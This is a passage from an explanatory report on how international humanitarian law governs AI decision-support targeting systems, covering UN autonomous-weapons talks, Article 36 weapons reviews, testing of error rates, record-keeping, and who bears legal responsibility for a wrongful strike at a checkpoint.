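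The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets, which the people conducting the attack have chosen, from a category whose members the system has to find. A drone that an officer sends to attack anyone with a rifle would count as an autonomous weapon, but one that he sends against three men he has identified would not. A program that lists everyone with a rifle for the officer's approval would also fall outside the text, although it uses the same category as the first drone.

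The draft required human judgement and control over autonomous weapons. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) described the draft's specific measures as practical operational guidance. Türkiye was ready to join the consensus only on the understanding that the references to human judgement create no standard beyond existing IHL and do not demand constant direct control. According to United Nations transcripts, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. States could accept the wording without agreeing on whether it added anything to the law.

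The treaty's review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a set of rules. Because the conference works by consensus, any state could block this. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to those two states' opposition. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026.

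The more advanced UN process excludes decision support, which belongs to a separate process on AI in the military domain. States have not begun negotiating a treaty in that separate process. General Assembly resolution 80/58, of December 2025, provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 among states, experts and organisations. Such exchanges can influence later negotiations but cannot produce binding rules. Human Rights Watch used the occasion to call for its moratorium and for talks on how the duty to take precautions applies to military AI.

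### The EU's two-person rule

Outside war, the EU AI Act of 2024 sets a more concrete standard for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for faces on a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

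The word "separately" matters, because a second reviewer who only repeats the first one's judgement catches no further errors.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It may require two people to confirm a face match before a shopping centre's guards stop anyone, but it would not prevent soldiers using an excluded system from acting on an unconfirmed match. The soldiers would still have to follow IHL. If a second trained person is available and the man on the camera poses no immediate danger, a separate check is a feasible precaution, and Article 57 already gives the soldiers a reason to make it.

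## Testing before use and responsibility afterwards

Before a flag reaches a reviewer at the checkpoint, somebody has already decided that the software is good enough to use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I governs that decision. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Some of the states that negotiated the Protocol wanted an international body to make these assessments, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The idea had little support, so each state reviews its own equipment.

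### Whether software that only advises needs a review

A program that recommends targets cannot hurt anyone by itself, so the dispute is over whether it counts as a "means" or "method" of warfare and therefore needs a legal review. In 2003 Justin McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces, defined means of warfare as equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), Buchan applies this definition to the Israeli systems Lavender, Where's Daddy? and The Gospel, and concludes that all three need a review because they help people find targets, even if people make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not need one. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) also counts target recognition as a means of warfare, whether it runs in a missile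 or a data centre.

The ICRC reaches a similar result through different reasoning. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC treats decision-support software as a means of warfare if it is built into a weapon platform, and as a method of warfare if it influences how weapons are used. They add that states have not yet addressed the question systematically.

Klonowska (2022), a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes four criteria for deciding whether a technology needs a review:

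1. Its use could lead to a violation of international law.
2. It is an integral part of important military decisions, such as the choice of targets.
3. It interprets or filters information instead of just displaying it.
4. Its intended use is in the conduct of hostilities.

Klonowska's example is a face recognition system that compares people filmed by a drone with a database of suspects and tends to misidentify some women. The system meets all four criteria even though a soldier decides whether to fire. At the checkpoint, the third criterion would exempt a plain camera feed from review, but not a weapon detector that analyses the feed. The first criterion is harder to apply, because a review is meant to find out whether a system could break the law. It works only if a plausible risk of a violation is enough to require a review.

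Buchan notes that fewer than 20 states are publicly known to review new weapons, although Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds more than 170. SIPRI (2017), the Stockholm peace research institute, described the procedures of nine: New Zealand, the United States, Britain and six other European countries, including Germany and Norway. The United States never ratified the Protocol but conducts reviews as a matter of policy. It reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a program that recommends targets at a headquarters may not be reviewed. Israel, which is also outside the treaty, calls reviews the best way to ensure that its means of warfare are lawful.

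The Netherlands and Switzerland said in 2017 that a targeting sensor built into a missile system belongs in the review, but that what else counts as a means of warfare was "up for debate". *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) describes a meeting that Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025, where governments explained how they review autonomous and AI-enabled capabilities. Some states do review military AI, then, but they usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any state has reviewed a stand-alone program that recommends people as targets.

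The Lieber Institute post suggests asking which of a system's functions international law regulates, instead of arguing over labels. That seems sensible because choosing whom to attack is among the most heavily regulated acts in war, and software that shapes the choice can cause as many wrongful deaths as a faulty missile.

A review can also approve a system for use only in certain conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather but badly otherwise. Commanders would receive a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it. A review could likewise set a maximum distance and a minimum light level for a weapon detector.

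Legal reviews consider a system's normal or expected use and disregard possible misuse. If a force's manual calls for careful checking but its staff have 20 seconds per name, the lawyers need to know that, because a 20-second check is the expected use.

### What an adequate test would measure

Lawyers cannot review a system properly without good test results, and a single accuracy figure is of little use to them. If a detector is wrong on 2% of 900 daylight clips and 40% of 100 dusk clips, its overall error rate is 5.8%, which is far from the actual rate in either condition. Testers therefore need to measure false positive and miss rates separately for each sensor, distance, place and population, and to check calibration in each place. A good record may not carry over to new conditions. Buchan warns that a system's success may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain why it distinguishes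 civilians from combatants.

Showing that errors are rare requires very large tests. In the earlier base-rate example, getting nine flags in ten right required a false positive rate of about 0.05%. To show with 95% confidence that a system's rate is that low, testers would have to run it on about 6,000 different people who are not targets without a single false flag. Testing every combination of two sensors, three distances and four districts separately would take 24 such tests, or about 144,000 people. A force is unlikely to test on that scale, but it can test the combinations it expects to meet most often and forbid use in the others.

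Shoker and Dorsey argued in August 2026 that even a thorough test of the software would be incomplete, and that states have to test the model together with its data, screens, operators, command structure and pace of work. AI companies mostly test language models under controlled conditions, to compare them with competitors or demonstrate their abilities. Such tests do not show what officers do when they receive thousands of outputs and have seconds for each.

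Invented results for a test with 100 fighters and 1,000 civilians show why this matters:

| Who decides | Fighters approved as targets | Civilians approved as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people without the software | 70 | 30 |
| People with the software, 20 minutes each | 85 | 20 |
| People with the software, 20 seconds each | 90 | 60 |

The software is equally accurate in the last two rows, but compared with people working alone, using it leads to ten fewer civilians being harmed at 20 minutes and 30 more at 20 seconds.

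Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. Applied strictly, this demand could keep out software that makes fewer mistakes than people do. The human baseline is poor. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were killed or injured. In the vast majority, people had overlooked signs of civilians or mistaken civilians for fighters. A test that includes people working without the software shows whether the software would reduce these mistakes.

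No exercise fully reproduces a war, because the participants know that nobody will die. A force therefore has to keep measuring errors after deployment, for example by inserting target identifications it knows to be wrong.

### Emblems and surrender

A system that looks for threats may have learned little about signs of protection. The red cross and red crescent mark hospitals and medical teams, but Devitt and colleagues point out that a coloured sign may not stand out on an infrared sensor, and that dust, cloud or darkness can hide it. They describe the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and attacks on hospitals in Yemen by the Saudi-led coalition. By their account, the forces mistook the hospitals for military targets even though the hospitals had reported their locations, displayed the emblem and were on no-strike lists. Most of the attacks in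 Yemen were on targets selected at short notice.

A test should show the system protective emblems through every sensor the force uses, and on tents and vehicles as well as buildings. It should include hurried attacks, to see whether staff still consult the no-strike list. It should also include hospitals without an emblem. They have the same legal protection, so the system must not treat a missing emblem as a sign of military use.

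Footage of real surrenders is scarce, but testers can film actors raising their hands, waving a white cloth, holding a rifle overhead or lying as if wounded, by day and at night. Other actors should make similar movements while preparing to fire. The system's delay matters as well as its accuracy. If a threat score refreshes every ten seconds, a man who drops his rifle just after a refresh will have an outdated score for almost ten seconds.

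### Testing again after an update

Suppliers update AI software often. An update can raise average accuracy while making one kind of error more common, such as mistaking irrigation pipes for rifles. Testers can detect this by running each new version on the same set of clips, which the developers must never train on, and on recent clips from where the force is fighting.

Views differ on whether each update also needs a new legal review. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Buchan holds that Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change, such as allowing defensive cyber software to pursue attackers into their own networks. Making a drone lighter would not qualify.

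The size of a code change is a poor guide to whether it is material. In the example based on Wolf's work, loosening the required match raised the share of wrong flags from 1% to 25% without any change to the program. A practical compromise would be to retest after every change, including changes to thresholds, screens and review times, and to consult lawyers when the error rates change.

### Who can do the testing

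The supplier often holds the best performance data, and the Lieber Institute post notes that contracts and trade secrets can keep the state from getting it. That does not excuse the state from review. Buchan explains that under Article 36 a buyer must conduct its own and may not rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another state.

The United States now has fewer people to check suppliers' claims. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps American forces avoid harming civilians, shrank from about 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to a Pentagon report cited by Shoker and Dorsey. Nine people can still give advice and help maintain tools such as the civilian layer for Maven, but at 20 minutes per site they could check only 216 sites in an eight-hour shift, compared with 960 for a staff of 40.

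In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff to 46, about half its previous size. The office still has a legal duty to assess major systems independently and report to Congress, but it has fewer people to study how soldiers use those systems. Shoker and Dorsey report that during the war with Iran, Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps.

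### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

Recorded data from the Vincennes let investigators correct what its crew remembered about Iran Air 655. Investigators of a strike that relied on AI would need comparable records of what both the software and the people did.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Original footage, including the minutes before the flag | What a careful reviewer could have seen |
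| Enhanced frames and the settings that produced them | Whether the software added the magazine |
| Scores, thresholds and the software version | Whether the force had tested the system as it was running |
| The reviewer's screen at the time | Whether the original frame or any warning was visible |
| Review time and the sources opened | How much checking was possible |
| Messages between sentry, reviewer and commander | Whether anybody's doubts reached the person deciding |

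Investigators may be unable to recreate what a reviewer saw, because a generative enhancer may produce a different picture each time it runs. The system therefore has to save the frame that the reviewer saw. Limited storage is a weak reason for keeping no records. An hour of compressed high-definition video takes up about two gigabytes, so an hour of footage for each of 1,000 targets would fit on one ordinary hard drive. The logs record how long a file was open but not whether anyone was looking at it.

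Human Rights Watch proposes a moratorium and makes traceability one of the conditions for lifting it. An article in Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, goes further and calls for mandatory disclosure of algorithms in post-strike reviews and for independent investigations like those in aviation. Armed forces will object that such disclosure would help the enemy, so the investigators should have security clearance, but the forces should still keep records.

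### A wrongful strike at the checkpoint

Suppose the soldiers kill the man near the checkpoint, and he turns out to be the farmer with the pipe. The records show that a captain approved the attack after looking for 20 seconds at an enhanced frame labelled "rifle, 0.9". The enhanced frame showed a magazine where the original showed only a dark blur. Nobody asked a sentry who had binoculars and a clear view. In an earlier test, two in five of the system's flags at dusk had been wrong. The brigade commander had read the results, but the captain had not. The supplier knew that its clean-up software sometimes drew magazines on plain tubes.

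The state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, it answers for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. Failing to ask the sentry was itself a violation of Article 57, so the farmer's family would not have to prove that anyone meant to kill a civilian, or show whether the captain or the software made the decisive mistake.

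If the soldiers had made every feasible check and reasonably believed that the farmer was a fighter, the state would have broken no rule and would owe his family nothing. Even after a clear violation, the family may not find a court that can hear the claim, because states are generally immune from suit in one another's courts.

### The approving officer

The captain could face discipline or a charge such as negligent killing under national law. A war crime is much harder to prove. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. The captain intended to attack this man, but honestly believed he was a fighter. Under Article 32 of the Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it means the accused lacked the required intent or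 knowledge. The mistake need not be reasonable, although a very unreasonable one makes it harder to believe that the captain was honest.

If the captain had read the test results and approved the attack without looking at the original frame, that would have been closer to recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. The Protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and in the *Galić* case the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this includes recklessness but not negligence. ICC judges have generally read the Rome Statute more narrowly, requiring that the accused either wanted the result or was virtually certain of it. A 40% chance that the man was a civilian would fall well short of virtual certainty.

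### The commander

The brigade commander knew that the system made errors at dusk and could have banned its use at that time of day. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points to Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, which cover commanders' duties. Under Article 86, a superior can face criminal or disciplinary responsibility if he had information that should have warned him of a subordinate's coming breach and did not take all feasible measures to prevent it.

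States have also made political commitments about commanders' conduct. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* discusses a declaration, endorsed by the United States and others, that calls on commanders to use "appropriate care" with AI systems. The paper interprets this as requiring a conscious decision informed by the system's function, the user's training, the target and the surroundings. The brigade commander would fail this standard, but the declaration is not legally binding.

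At the ICC, command responsibility makes a commander liable only if his forces committed a crime. If the captain's honest mistake means there was no crime, the commander is not liable as his superior. He is not liable as the program's superior either, because a program is not a subordinate who can commit crimes.

*Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* lists perpetration through another person among the ways to commit an international crime, and under the Rome Statute that other person need not be guilty. A commander who lowered a threshold because he wanted civilians killed could therefore be guilty even if every officer below him acted honestly. The prosecution would still have to prove the commander's intent.

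The number of attacks could help to prove that a commander knew civilians would be attacked. If he has 100 people attacked on flags that are wrong two times in five, he should expect about 40 of them to be civilians and can be practically certain that some are. A prosecutor could argue that this near-certainty meets the ICC's strict standard of knowledge, although no single attack does. The defence would answer that he wanted to hit only fighters and that each person was more likely than not to be one. The law does not clearly settle which argument should win.

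A pending case could partly clarify superiors' responsibility. The ICC's 2024 arrest warrants allege that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, are responsible as civilian superiors for intentional attacks on civilians. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that the court, when assessing those attacks, might examine how Israel used decision-support systems.

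### The supplier

Bechrakis (2026), in *Code of War*, asks who is responsible when privately designed systems shape the use of force long before anyone reaches the battlefield. The ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026), published on its law blog in October, considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be criminally liable for war crimes under the Rome Statute's rules on complicity.

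The Statute allows the ICC to try people but not companies, so the accused would have to be a manager or an engineer. Article 25(3)(c) covers anyone who helps to commit a crime, including by "providing the means", but only if their purpose is to facilitate it. Selling a defective product for profit does not meet that test. Article 25(3)(d) also covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime, knowing that the group intends to commit it. Both provisions require somebody else's crime or attempted crime, so the captain's honest mistake would probably protect the supplier too.

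The case would be stronger if the supplier stayed involved. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) predicts that many AI products will need constant monitoring and updates from their suppliers during use, and that some armed forces will depend on suppliers' advice. An engineer who keeps adjusting thresholds for a unit after learning that it deliberately attacks civilians knows far more than one who sold the program two years earlier. The backgrounder also notes that such involvement can raise the question of whether a company's staff or property have become lawful targets.

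The company could also face a civil claim. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 *Boyle* decision shields military contractors from many claims if they followed government specifications and warned of dangers they knew about and the government did not. The supplier in the example knew about the invented magazines, so its defence could depend on whether it had told the army.

### The argument over a responsibility gap

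The example shows how several people can contribute to a wrongful death without any of them being clearly guilty of a war crime. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, call this an accountability chasm and use Gaza as their case study. Blanchard and Bruun identify two causes, drawn from the debate on autonomous weapons, that could also affect decision support. It can be impossible to explain why a system produced an output, and many people's decisions affect that output, from the system's design to its use. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues for rules on autonomous weapons that reach beyond individual human intent.

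Defenders of the existing rules can reply that honest mistakes escaped punishment as war crimes long before AI. The inspector general found no violation of the law of war in the 2021 Kabul strike, where the people involved had misread the video themselves. Criminal law reserves its heaviest penalties for people who choose to do wrong, while state responsibility and military discipline cover other cases. Investigators can also examine the decisions to buy the system, set its threshold and limit the review to 20 seconds.

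That reply is convincing about a single mistake, but less so about a system that keeps repeating it. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) observes that human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate, and proposes accountability for the errors of the whole system. Criminal courts are poorly suited to this because they try individuals.

Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would require no proof of fault. They want judges to adapt the rules on command responsibility and accomplices instead. The defence would probably invoke Article 22 of the Rome Statute against such a change, because it requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

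Often the rules exist and nobody enforces them. In September 2026, Justice in Conflict's *If Israel won’t prosecute those responsible for the World Central Kitchen Attack* reported that the Israeli army had ended its inquiry into the 2024 drone strikes that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers. The army decided against a criminal investigation and gave no explanation.

Weak enforcement and the strict requirement of intent also give armed forces a reason not to test. If the brigade commander had never ordered the dusk test, he could have said, as honestly as the captain, that he trusted the score. A duty to test before use, and to send the results to everyone who approves attacks, would make that defence much harder to raise.
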